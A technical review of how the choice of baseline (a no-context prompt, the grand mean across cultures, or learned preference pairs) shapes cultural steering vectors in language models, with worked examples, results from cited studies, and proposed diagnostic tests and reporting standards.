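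The study's other results bear on the choice between a neutral baseline and the grand mean. AxBench, the steering benchmark it uses, supplies a shared set of examples that show none of the concepts, the nearest equivalent to a no-context prompt. Measuring from the grand mean gave better steering than the ordinary difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Discarding the shared spread raised scores by another 0.17 to 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 2. AxBench's concepts are mostly topics, and cultures may not behave the same way. But the experiment would be easy to repeat on culture means, because Veselovsky and Khanuja both used one of the three models, the Gemma-2-9B chat model.

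Using five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit. The average score was highest with 20 and fell with 50. Telling the model to write about the concept still worked better on this benchmark, scoring about 1.0, while the method scored 0.78 in Llama and 0.84 in Gemma.

### Learning the direction from preferred answers

The method in *YaPO* subtracts no average at all. It starts with a vector of zeros and adjusts it through training on pairs of answers to the same question, where $y^{+}$ is the preferred answer for a culture and $y^{-}$ is a dispreferred one. In a simpler form of the method, which works directly on an activation $h$, training increases

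$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid h+v)}{\pi(y^{+} \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid h+v)}{\pi(y^{-} \mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The value rises when adding $v$ makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the dispreferred one. Half the time, training subtracts the vector and rewards a shift toward the dispreferred answer, so the vector works in both directions. The full method learns changes to sparse autoencoder features instead of changes to $h$.

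Here the comparison is between the preferred and dispreferred answers in each pair. If the dispreferred answers are American, training will produce a vector that steers away from American answers. If they come from Egypt and the preferred ones from Morocco, the vector will capture that difference instead. Both answers follow the same question, so a cue like "I am from Morocco" comes before both and cancels out. The unsteered model also appears in both fractions, so training measures every change from the model's default.

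The study's dataset is a demanding test because it compares countries that share a language. Gemini wrote the answers, and the researchers filtered them. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B, in per cent, on questions that name the country:

| Country or region | Unsteered | Difference of means | Difference of means, features | Learned vector | Learned, features (YaPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
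| Brazil | 23.4 | 44.0 | 21.1 | 27.9 | 41.6 |
| Mozambique | 21.8 | 40.9 | 44.9 | 28.0 | 37.2 |
| Portugal | 33.5 | 43.5 | 50.9 | 37.6 | 53.2 |
| Egypt | 43.1 | 46.7 | 41.8 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 16.1 | 16.8 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 20.2 |
| Levant | 15.0 | 12.1 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Morocco | 12.6 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 13.6 | 14.0 |

For the Portuguese-speaking countries, a plain difference of means did about as well as YaPO, with averages of 42.8% and 44.0%. For the Levant and Morocco, the difference of means made the answers worse. YaPO had the best or joint best result in all four Arabic-speaking places, but its gains were only 1.4 to 4.6 points, and accuracy in three of the four stayed at about 20% or lower. Learning from preferences seems to avoid some of the damage that averaging does among similar cultures, but the model still doesn't seem to distinguish those cultures very well. It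 may also have learned too little about Morocco for any vector to help much.

Learned vectors are harder to interpret than differences of means. A researcher can list what went into an average, but training may produce any change that favours the preferred answers, including a shift toward Gemini's phrasing if the two kinds of answer differ in style. To check for this, a researcher would need dispreferred answers from the same writer, in the same style and of similar length.

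### The options side by side

The table uses Turkey as its example. "Remaining bias" means the main way one culture can still influence the directions for all the others.

| Baseline | Question | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| No-context prompt | What changes when the prompt names Turkey? | The model's default, plus the marking cue |
| Grand mean | How does Turkey differ from the average culture on the list? | Who is on the list, and who wrote the texts |
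| General text | How do texts about Turkey differ from ordinary text? | The cultural mix of the corpus |
| "I live in the United States" | How does Turkey differ from America? | America is the reference, but openly |
| "I live in a country" | How does Turkey differ from an unnamed country? | The model's default |
| Opposite answer to a dilemma | How does one value differ from its opposite? | The axes, the dilemmas and the wording of the options |
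| Opposite person from Turkey | How do more typical residents differ from less typical ones? | The model's idea of "opposite values" |
| English translation | How does Turkish differ from English? | English is the reference for every language |
| Average of the other languages | How does Turkish differ from the average language on the list? | Which languages are on the list |
| Another culture | How does Turkey differ from Greece? | Uneven prompts for the two countries |
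| Grand mean, minus shared spread | What is distinctive of Turkey and varies less elsewhere? | The list, through both the average and the spread |
| Dispreferred answers | What makes the preferred Turkish answers more likely? | Who wrote the answers, and which ones they marked as wrong |

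## Do reading a culture and steering toward it need different baselines?

Reading a culture and steering toward it often need different baselines. Steering moves a model, so the right vector depends on where the model starts. If the prompt names no culture, the model starts at its default, and that default is the right baseline to subtract even if it is culturally loaded. Reading has no such starting point, and the same baseline causes confusion there. This argument is theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested it directly on cultures. It treats activations as points that simple addition can move, which is only roughly true of real models.

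### Steering as a displacement

Suppose that a model's activation is at $s$ and we want it at the culture mean $m_B$. The vector that takes it there is $m_B - s$. With a no-context prompt the model starts at $b$, so the vector is B's direction measured from the default:

$$b + (m_B - b) = m_B$$

An Anglo-American $b$ is not a problem for steering. Without steering, the model would give an Anglo-American answer, and a vector that doesn't remove that content won't produce a Turkish one.

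In the four-culture example, where the default is (3, 1, 0) and B's mean is (−1, 2, 1), adding B's direction from the grand mean instead gives (2, 3, 0). This misses B by (3, 1, −1), which equals $b - g$, the gap between the default and the average culture. The result is closer to the home culture A, 2.4 units away, than to B, 3.3 units away. Increasing the steering strength hardly helps, because the closest this direction can get to B, at $\alpha = 1.2$, is still 3.3 units away.

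*Representation Surgery* (2024) proves a more general version for affine functions, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a vector. Some of these functions change the activations of a source class so that a linear probe can't tell them from those of a target class. The one that does this with the smallest average squared change only adds a vector, the target mean minus the source mean. If the source class is "prompts that name no culture", this vector is the direction measured from the default.

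The theorem applies only when the function changes only activations from the source class, so it gives no reason to add the vector to an activation that already belongs to the target class.

The baseline also has to match the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues computed theirs from quiz questions ending in "My guess is" and then used the vectors on bedtime stories. $b$ is unlikely to be the same halfway through a story, where the model's default may be more or less American than in a quiz.

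### When the prompt already names the culture

Users often mention where they live. If the prompt has already brought the model to $m_B$, the right displacement is zero, and any push goes too far:

| Prompt | Start | After adding B minus default | After adding B minus grand mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names no culture | (3, 1, 0) | (−1, 2, 1), exactly B | (2, 3, 0), 3.3 from B |
| Names B | (−1, 2, 1) | (−5, 3, 2), 4.2 from B | (−2, 4, 1), 2.2 from B |

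The default baseline is better in the first row and worse in the second. When it overshoots, it mostly moves further from A, and it doubles the marking cue to a value that no prompt in the example produces. The grand-mean direction doubles B's distance from the average culture and does not change the cue.

Steering from the default at strength 2 ends at the same point as the first overshoot, since $b + 2(m_B - b) = m_B + (m_B - b)$. Veselovsky and colleagues steered their stories and recipes at strength 2, so the Turkish ones should have gone well past Turkey. Yet on the multiple-choice questions, where they also tried strengths up to 2, steering worked less well than naming the country in the prompt. They added the vector at a single layer and only to newly generated tokens, so later layers could still attend to an unsteered prompt, which probably weakened the effect. A strength of 1 in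 a real model therefore need not produce one full displacement.

There is also evidence that a prompt can override steering. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used regression to find directions that predict the characters' scores on five traits. Steering along the extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose to describe itself, but had limited influence on open-ended text or when the prompt contained other context. This suggests that the effects of prompting and steering are not additive, because if they were, a description in the prompt would shift the result without weakening the steering.

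This could be because the effect of steering levels off. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified transformer and then tested eleven language models. As steering strength increased, the probability that the text contained the target concept mostly rose along an S-shaped curve. A prompt that names Turkey may already put the model near the top of that curve, where it flattens. However, the judge in these tests checked only whether the concept was present, so it could not detect when there was too much of it.

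In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja and colleagues steered on top of prompts that began "I am from", which is the case in the second row of the table. The judges preferred the result to naming the country alone. The strengths were modest, at 0.25 for eight countries, 0.5 for thirteen and 1 for Russia only. But because they steered at every layer, a strength of 0.5 does not mean half a displacement. They also chose each strength by its effect on prompts that named no country, which is the case in the other row.

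### Does overshooting produce caricature?

*CoMPosT* (2023), a framework for detecting caricature in simulated people, defines caricature as exaggerating the characteristics that distinguish a subject from others. A caricature therefore needs a norm, which a steering vector's baseline can provide. If the baseline is the grand mean, steering too far exaggerates what distinguishes B from other cultures, which is caricature in the ordinary sense. With an American default as the baseline, it instead exaggerates whatever is un-American about B, and the result may look more like a generic foreigner.

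Some targets are easier to overshoot than others. It makes sense to ask for more sycophancy, but a model steered to be "more Turkish than Turkey" no longer matches a real culture. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar difference between traits and identities. Steering scored over 60 points higher than prompting for hallucination, but 40 to 60 points lower for specific people such as Marie Curie and professions such as doctor. A culture seems closer to an identity than to a trait, because it has many features that have to fit together.

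The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues gives a way to predict which features strong steering will exaggerate. For each possible next token $z$, they compare its typical log probability in the target texts $P$ and the baseline texts $N$:

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \log p(z \mid x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \log p(z \mid x)$$

As the strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep becoming more likely, until they dominate the output.

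Suppose "village" is 20 times as likely in texts about Turkey as in the model's default texts, but no more likely than in texts about other cultures. Suppose also that "rakı" is 10 times as likely in texts about Turkey as in either of the other two sets of texts. With the default as the baseline, $M$ is 3.0 for "village" and 2.3 for "rakı", so "village" comes to dominate the output under strong steering. With other cultures as the baseline, the values are 0 and 2.3, so "rakı" dominates instead, and neither output would be a good imitation of a Turkish writer.

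In many of their experiments, the baseline was text that the model generated from an empty prompt, which is about as close to an unmarked default as possible. None of the 12 concepts was a culture. At very high steering strength, the most likely tokens did fit the concept, such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy. But these tokens generally had the most extreme values of $M$ only at the final layer, not at the intermediate layers where researchers usually steer. The prediction about villages and rakı is therefore speculative.

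There is little direct evidence on how steering strength affects stereotyping. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) studied image models in which a text prompt can steer attention. Shown two women and two men, the models picked a woman as "the person" 54.5% of the time with steering off and 15.4% with it on. Biases involving race grew with steering strength. However, the steering in these models comes from trained internal components, so the results apply to culture vectors only by analogy.

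For culture, Veselovsky and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since GPT-4o mostly rated their texts steered at strength 2 as less stereotyped than texts from prompts that named the country. Khanuja and colleagues warn that over-steering "could produce caricatures". When they combined steering with the country's name, the combination won more rarity comparisons than it lost for all 22 countries. But a rare detail can come from real knowledge or from exaggeration, and a rarity score doesn't distinguish the two. It would help to have judges from the culture rate stereotyping at several steering strengths for each baseline.

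According to *Shachi* (2025), which reproduces the CoMPosT experiments, one of the two caricature scores tests whether a simulated persona can be distinguished from a default persona. If that default is American, an exaggerated American persona could pass as normal because it differs little from the default.

### Reading has no starting point

A researcher who reads an activation usually wants to know which of several cultures it belongs to. The grand mean is a suitable baseline for this, and in the four-culture example it gives C a negative score on B's direction. The default direction instead measures how far the activation has moved from the default towards B. This score doesn't distinguish belonging to B from differing from the default, so C gets a high score although it is B's opposite on the second coordinate.

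This matters when researchers check whether steering has worked. If they measured progress along the direction they had steered with, a model that ended up at C by mistake would count as 78% of the way to B. It would be safer to steer with one direction and check with another, or to compare the activation with every culture mean.

Some reading tasks need the default as a baseline, such as detecting whether an answer differs from it at all. Steering sometimes needs another baseline. For example, adapting a Greek story for Turkish readers starts from Greek culture, so the vector to add is the Turkish mean minus the Greek mean.

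A direction that works well for reading a trait also may not work well for steering toward it. Frising and Balcells' directions cleanly separated adjectives that fit a trait from adjectives that contradict it, but gave much less control over what the model wrote.

### Setting a value instead of adding one

Overshoot happens because the push is the same wherever the model starts. An alternative is to set the activation's coordinate along a direction to a target value $t$:

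$$h' = h + (t - h\cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length one. When researchers do this to a sparse autoencoder feature, they call it clamping.

If $t$ is B's own value, $m_B \cdot \hat v$, a model that is already at B doesn't move. A model that starts at the default lands on B if B's direction was computed from the default. If the direction was computed from the grand mean, the model reaches (1.8, 3.4, 0), the closest point to B along that direction. Setting a value therefore prevents overshoot with either baseline, but it can't correct a wrong direction.

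The direction $\hat v$ still depends on the baseline. Setting every number in the activation to its Turkish average would remove the need for a baseline, but it would also erase the user's question. Keeping the question means changing only the cultural part of the activation, and identifying that part again requires comparing Turkey with something else.

Removing or switching a concept raises the same problem. *MidSteer* (2026), a general framework for editing concepts, erases a concept by setting its coordinate to zero and switches it by reversing the coordinate's sign. In the four-culture example, switching B along its direction from the default gives (2.1, 1.2, 0.2), which is close to the default and roughly matches America. Switching it along the direction from the grand mean gives (1, −2, 1), which matches none of the four cultures. Both operations also treat zero as the absence of the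 concept. This makes little sense in a real model unless the researcher first subtracts a reference, because the offset puts ordinary activations far from zero.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) is more concerned with side effects. It describes steering as moving a probe's reading to a target value while changing as little else as possible. In its example, steering from "male" to "female" in a straight line also makes the unrelated word "friend" more likely. Its alternative, dual steering, preserves the probabilities of off-target words. This makes the unsteered model the reference for everything except the target, so a model steered towards Turkish food in this way could still describe American houses and holidays.

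A target can also come from outside the model. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* uses survey positions as targets, but still adds a fixed vector to reach them. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* suggests that the steering method it used as a control did poorly partly because one fixed direction doesn't suit a target with six separate preferences. The paper's main method instead adjusts to each scenario.

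*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, includes work that uses affine functions to match the spread of the target class as well as its mean. For culture, this might preserve some of the variety in Turkish answers, whereas adding a vector would keep the American variety and only move its centre. But mapping one class onto another requires activations from both, so the researcher still has to choose a class to map from.

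Long conversations offer some indirect evidence about steering with a fixed vector. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B for 20 turns and counted the replies that were both fluent and about the target concept. With an ordinary difference of means, the share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in repetition. Later turns already contain steered text, so the model may no longer start near the baseline. With Linear-AcT, which fits an affine function from reference texts to target texts, the share fell less, from 52% to 37%. But Xenos and colleagues' own method also adds a fixed vector, and its share fell only from 93% to 80%. So a cleaner direction may matter more than whether the vector is fixed.

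### Comparing baselines on the same model

No published study seems to have compared the default and the grand mean as baselines for culture directions while keeping everything else the same. Veselovsky and Khanuja steered the same model, but their studies differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the baseline. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* tested the same vectors on prompts with and without the name of the region. Naming the region barely changed the best layer in Qwen2.5-72B, which moved from 3 to 2 for multiple-choice questions and from 7 to 8 for short answers. However, these were language vectors with a single type of baseline, and the study leaves a comparison with culture-specific vectors to future work.

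The closest comparison is Xenos and colleagues' test on AxBench, where the grand mean beat the ordinary difference of means in three models. In Gemma-2-9B, the ordinary difference of means scored 0.48 out of 2. The grand mean alone scored about 0.66, estimated from the 0.84 it reached with their filtering step and the gain from that step. They scaled all the vectors to length one and chose the best strength for each, so the advantage did not come from differences in vector length.

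This result counts against the displacement argument. The test prompts didn't ask for the concept, so the model should have started near the concept-free examples, and subtracting those should have worked best. This may be because AxBench's concept examples share something irrelevant, such as a writing style, that the concept-free examples lack. Subtracting the grand mean would remove it, while subtracting a concept-free baseline would leave it in the vector.

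The shared component may be more useful for cultures. In Veselovsky and colleagues' two-option test, a vector averaged over the other four countries achieved more than four fifths of the Turkish vector's gain, and subtracting the grand mean would remove most of that shared component. If someone repeated their experiment with both baselines, the default should work better when the prompt names no country if the displacement argument is right, while the grand mean should work better if the AxBench result also holds for cultures.

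## How can a researcher test whether a baseline is culturally loaded?

A researcher can test one baseline without waiting for a study that compares several. Some tests need only the culture means and the baseline, and others require steering or new prompts.

### Where the default lies among the countries

The most direct test is to place the no-context activation on a map of the countries. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) made a similar map for characters, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and asked 240 questions in every role. A judge model filtered out responses that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining responses to get role vectors. They then subtracted the mean role vector and ran principal component analysis.

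They also recorded the model's default, using the same questions with no role. These answers came from five conditions, one without any system prompt and four with neutral instructions such as "Respond as yourself". With $u_j$ for component $j$, $r$ for a role vector and $b$ for the default, the default's relative position is

$$p_j = \frac{b \cdot u_j - \min_r (r \cdot u_j)}{\max_r (r \cdot u_j) - \min_r (r \cdot u_j)}$$

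The distance to the nearer end is the smaller of $p_j$ and $1 - p_j$, so it is 0 at either end and 0.5 in the middle. On the first component, the default was 0.03 from the end with consultants and reviewers. On the other nine components in the top ten, it was 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end. The default assistant therefore has a definite place among the other characters. If Lu and colleagues had used it as the baseline for the roles, every role's direction would have included a shift away from consultants.

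To repeat this with countries, a researcher would ask the same questions with "I live in Turkey", "I live in Japan" and so on, compute the culture means, and find their principal components. The researcher would then project the no-context average onto those components and see which countries are nearby. If the average were at the edge, next to the United States and the United Kingdom, that would be good evidence of an Anglo-American baseline.

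The result depends on which countries are on the list. In the four-culture example, the default has the same position as the home culture A on the first component, at the edge. Without A, the other three cultures lie on a straight line, and the default projects to a point 0.25 from the nearer end. That position looks unremarkable, although the default is 4.1 units from the line. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their set of roles is probably incomplete, and any list of countries has the same problem. Researchers should therefore report the default's distance from the map as well as its position on it.

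Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, show why both numbers matter. They gave a survey of cultural values to JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. JEV answered as 12 American personas, as 12 matching Saudi ones, and with no persona. With $\bar u$ and $\bar s$ for the average American and Saudi results on six dimensions of values, the default's position between them is

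$$t = \frac{(b - \bar u)\cdot(\bar s - \bar u)}{\lVert \bar s - \bar u \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 is level with the American personas and 1 is level with the Saudi ones. The default scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. In English, it was also 61.0 points away from the line between the two groups, which are 100.3 points apart. JEV's default is therefore closer to its American personas than to its Saudi ones, but it isn't very close to either. A test with two countries also can't show whether a third would match better.

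With activations, we can expect the no-context prompt to lie some distance from the map because it lacks the marking cue. All the country prompts contain the cue, so it doesn't contribute to the differences between countries and no component represents it. In the four-culture example, the default has $t = 0$ on the line from A to B, and the cue accounts for all of its remaining distance of 1.

A researcher can also check whether the map resembles real cultural differences. Arif and colleagues, who found that naming the United States moved the activation least, compared the distances between country means with distances in the World Values Survey. For the 43 countries in both sets, the rank correlation was 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.28 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.52 in Qwen-3.5-27B. These maps match the survey only loosely, so a default near the United States on such a map need not reflect American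 values.

### How much the directions share

The next statistic is the shared component's part of the directions' average squared length:

$$R = \frac{\lVert g - b \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \lVert m_c - b \rVert^2}$$

In the four-culture example, $R$ is 11/16.5, or two thirds. The shared component is also the average of all the directions, so readers can calculate $R$ from published directions if the researchers haven't scaled them to length one.

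A low $R$ doesn't show that a baseline is neutral, because $R$ is always zero for the grand mean, even if English-speaking countries make up most of the list.

A high $R$ can come from sampling noise, because any error in the baseline enters every direction. If naming a country had no effect on a model, and the 22 culture means and the baseline differed only through equal amounts of noise, $R$ would still be about 0.52. To correct for this, a researcher can split the prompts into two halves and compute every mean once from each half. The researcher then replaces the squared length of $g - b$ in the numerator with the dot product of its two versions, and does the same for each term in the denominator. Errors that are independent between the halves cancel on average in these products.

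$R$ also combines the default's cultural content with the marking cue. To separate them, the researcher can split $g - b$ into a part that lies along the differences between countries and a part perpendicular to all of them. In the example, the first part accounts for 10 of the 11 units of squared length, and the cue accounts for the remaining 1. A random vector of several thousand numbers would have less than 1% of its squared length along the differences between 22 countries. In a real model, this chance level is probably higher because activations vary mostly along relatively few directions.

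The results for roles allow a rough version of this calculation. The Assistant Axis is the default minus the mean of the role vectors, which is the roles' shared component with its sign reversed. In the middle layer of all three models, its cosine with the first principal component was above 0.71. Squaring the cosine shows that at least half of the axis's squared length lay along the line on which the roles differed most. An identical cue in every prompt would not easily explain a similar result for countries. But some country names are more common than others, which could also create differences along the map.

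### Swapping the baseline

Recomputing the directions with a second baseline shows how much they depend on the first. In the four-culture example, these are the cosines between each culture's direction from the no-context baseline and its direction from the grand mean:

| Culture | Cosine between the two versions |
|---|---|
| A (home culture) | 0.00 |
| B | 0.63 |
| C | 0.88 |
| D | 0.93 |

The home culture's direction changes completely, but D's direction hardly changes because D differs from the average culture in much the same way as it differs from A. Reporting this check only for D would hide the problem.

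Two directions extracted with the same method also differ slightly, so researchers need a standard against which to compare the cosines. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B with smaller samples of 30 roles and 50 questions. Two runs in English had a cosine of 0.969, and two in Swahili had a cosine of 0.886. By those standards, a cosine of 0.88 after a change of baseline would be a real difference in English but might be noise in Swahili. Researchers should repeat the extraction with the same baseline before they try a different one.

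The second baseline should have different weaknesses from the first. "I live in a country" may call up the same default as a no-context prompt, in which case close agreement between the two wouldn't show that either is neutral. A grand mean that weights regions equally would be better. If the directions change a lot with the baseline, the cosines alone don't show which baseline is loaded.

### Steering towards the suspected home culture

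If a model's default is already American, steering it towards America should change little. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* applies this reasoning to its 53 persona traits. A judge model scored how strongly each response showed a trait, from 0 to 100, and the study classified the traits by two numbers, the score without steering and the average gain at the highest strength:

- Natural traits scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points.
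- Steerable traits scored below 70 and gained at least 10 points, with scores trending upwards in at least one layer.
- Intractable traits scored below 70 and gained no more than 10 points, or the method produced no usable signal.

The table gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order:

| Type of trait | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician, such as empathy | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
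| General, such as sarcasm | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Primary-school teaching, such as patience | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| Total | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 5 |

The gpt-oss-20b column omits the trait "evil" because the model refused to write the examples needed to extract a direction. Moving the baseline cut-off to 65 or 75 changed no labels, but moving the cut-off for gains to 5 or 15 changed up to 10 labels per model.

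Natural traits are consistent with the idea that steering does little when a model already has the target trait, but a ceiling on scores could also explain them. Labels based on the unsteered score and on whether the model refused to produce examples agreed with the full results for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Steering therefore added little evidence about the defaults beyond what the unsteered responses provided.

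Steering sometimes lowered the score for the trait it targeted, which a ceiling doesn't explain. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards humour, a natural trait, lowered the humour score by 27.4 points, and steering towards emotional containment lowered the containment score by 15.4. Strong steering may have damaged the responses generally, and similar damage could hide a real gain elsewhere.

An American direction from a no-context baseline may also consist mostly of the marking cue and noise, and so fail to make any answer more American. To check, the researcher can add the direction to a prompt that names Turkey. If it has no effect there either, the problem is the direction, and its weak effect when no country is named isn't evidence about the default. If it makes the answers to the Turkey prompt more American but changes little when no country is named, an American default becomes a better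 explanation.

Measuring the log odds of the American answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability, reduces the ceiling problem. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is as large as one from 50% to about 68%. Free-form comparisons can also hit a ceiling, which may explain Khanuja and colleagues' many ties for the United States. In Veselovsky and colleagues' two-option quiz, Gemma2-9b-it had plenty of room to improve because its unsteered answers about the United States were close to chance.

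### Steering backwards

Subtracting a Turkish direction should move the model towards whatever baseline Turkey was contrasted with. If the model gives American answers whether the researcher subtracts the Turkish, Japanese or Nigerian direction, the baseline is probably American.

The starting point matters, because a model that starts at an American default may stay closest to America after almost any small push. It is better to start from a prompt that names a third country. In the four-culture example, subtracting B's direction from D's mean gives these results:

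| Baseline of B's direction | Where the model ends up | Nearest culture |
|---|---|---|
| No-context prompt | (3, −2, 0) | A, 3.2 units away |
| Grand mean | (0, −3, 1) | C, 1.4 units away |

With the no-context baseline, the model moves from D to the home culture, which has no particular relation to B. With the grand mean, it moves from D to C, which is B's opposite on the second coordinate.

The questions need answer options from several cultures, as in Veselovsky and colleagues' five-option test, though free-form text would be better. Even then, getting American answers doesn't prove that the baseline was the model's default for a prompt with no cultural context. Directions measured from the grand mean sum to zero, so subtracting the Turkish direction is the same as adding all the others. If many of those are for English-speaking countries, the answers may well become more American with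 this baseline too.

The test should begin with weak steering, because strong reverse steering may produce something other than a culture. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant, Qwen 3 32B invented human biographies, including an economist born in São Paulo, while Gemma 2 27B preferred non-human characters. At extreme strengths, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma took on a mystical, theatrical style. A researcher who saw only the strongest setting could easily mistake this style for a culture's way of speaking.

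### Changing the wording and language

A single no-context prompt can't show how much the default depends on the prompt's wording. Asseri and Asseri asked JEV their questions in eight wordings and two languages. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the default was closer to the American personas than to the Saudi ones, with positions from −0.26 to 0.13. The exception was an Arabic prompt that asked which answer an undescribed respondent would choose. It moved the default to 0.53, about halfway between the two, perhaps because someone who answers a survey in Arabic probably speaks Arabic. The same wording in English had no such effect, so varying only the language or only the wording could have missed this.

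Language also changes the default inside a model. Yoo and colleagues extracted the Assistant Axis in 31 languages, using translated roles and questions and a new default for each language. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Given how well repeated runs agreed in each language, two noisy copies of the same axis should have a cosine of about 0.93, so noise doesn't explain the Swahili result.

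Languages with more web pages generally had axes more similar to the English one, with a rank correlation of 0.774. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of 0.621 despite its large presence on the web. The default and the roles come from the same language, so the subtraction should remove most of what is specific to that language. But a low cosine doesn't show whether the default changed, the roles changed, or both did. The axis describes how assistant-like a model is, so these results don't show that the default becomes culturally Kenyan or Tanzanian in Swahili. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts and nobody checked the translations, which adds some uncertainty for less common languages.

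A researcher can translate the country prompts and the no-context prompts and make a separate map in each language. If the Turkish no-context prompts fall near Turkey and the Japanese ones near Japan, the language works as a cue, and no single no-context prompt can serve as a neutral baseline for both. If the no-context prompts fall near the United States in every language, the American default doesn't depend on English. The no-context prompts should also vary in topic, since a question's topic can affect the answer even when the question names no country.

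Averaging over many wordings, as Lu and colleagues did with their neutral instructions, gives a more stable baseline. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the wordings share, and it hides differences between them, so researchers should also report the result for each wording.

### Random vectors and shuffled countries

Adding any vector to a model's activations can change its answers, so a steering test needs a control. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* used random vectors, applied at the same layers and with the same multiplier as the language vectors. The random vectors had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-72B.

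Random vectors are a useful control, but the study averaged the effects of four of them before comparing the result with the effect of a single language vector. Averaging four independent effects halves their typical size, so the random vectors would look weaker even if each one had as much effect as a language vector. Showing the effect of each random vector separately is fairer. The random vectors also need to be the same length as the language vector, because adding a longer vector usually has a larger effect.

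Outperforming random vectors shows only that a direction has a particular effect. A Turkish direction extracted with a culturally loaded baseline would probably pass this test, since "less American" is also a particular effect.

Shuffling the country labels is a more relevant control. The researcher keeps the no-context prompts unchanged and randomly assigns the country prompts to made-up countries. Each made-up country's mean is then close to the grand mean, so its direction is roughly $g - b$, the shared component. If this direction makes answers about Turkey nearly as Turkish as the real Turkish direction does, most of the real direction's effect isn't specific to Turkey. With the grand mean as baseline, the shuffled directions contain only noise and should have little effect.

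Such controls are still uncommon. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* lists random vectors of matching length, shuffled labels and systematic reverse steering among the checks it did not include.

### What a paper should report

A paper that extracts culture directions should give readers enough information to judge the baseline:

- The full text of the baseline prompts, their language and topics, and the layer and token positions of the activations.
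- Whether every culture has the same baseline, and whether the researchers selected prompts according to the model's answers.
- The list of cultures, the weight of each one, and the number and source of its texts.
- The length of each direction before any scaling.
- The value of $R$, corrected for noise, and how much of the shared component lies along the differences between countries.
- The default's position among the countries and its distance from the map, for each wording and language.
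- The cosines between directions from different baselines, next to the cosines between repeated runs with the same baseline.
- For steering, the unsteered scores, the results for the suspected home culture, and the results of reverse steering and the controls.
- The culture means and the baseline themselves, as well as the finished directions.

The last item would help most, because anyone with the means can subtract a different baseline without running the model again.
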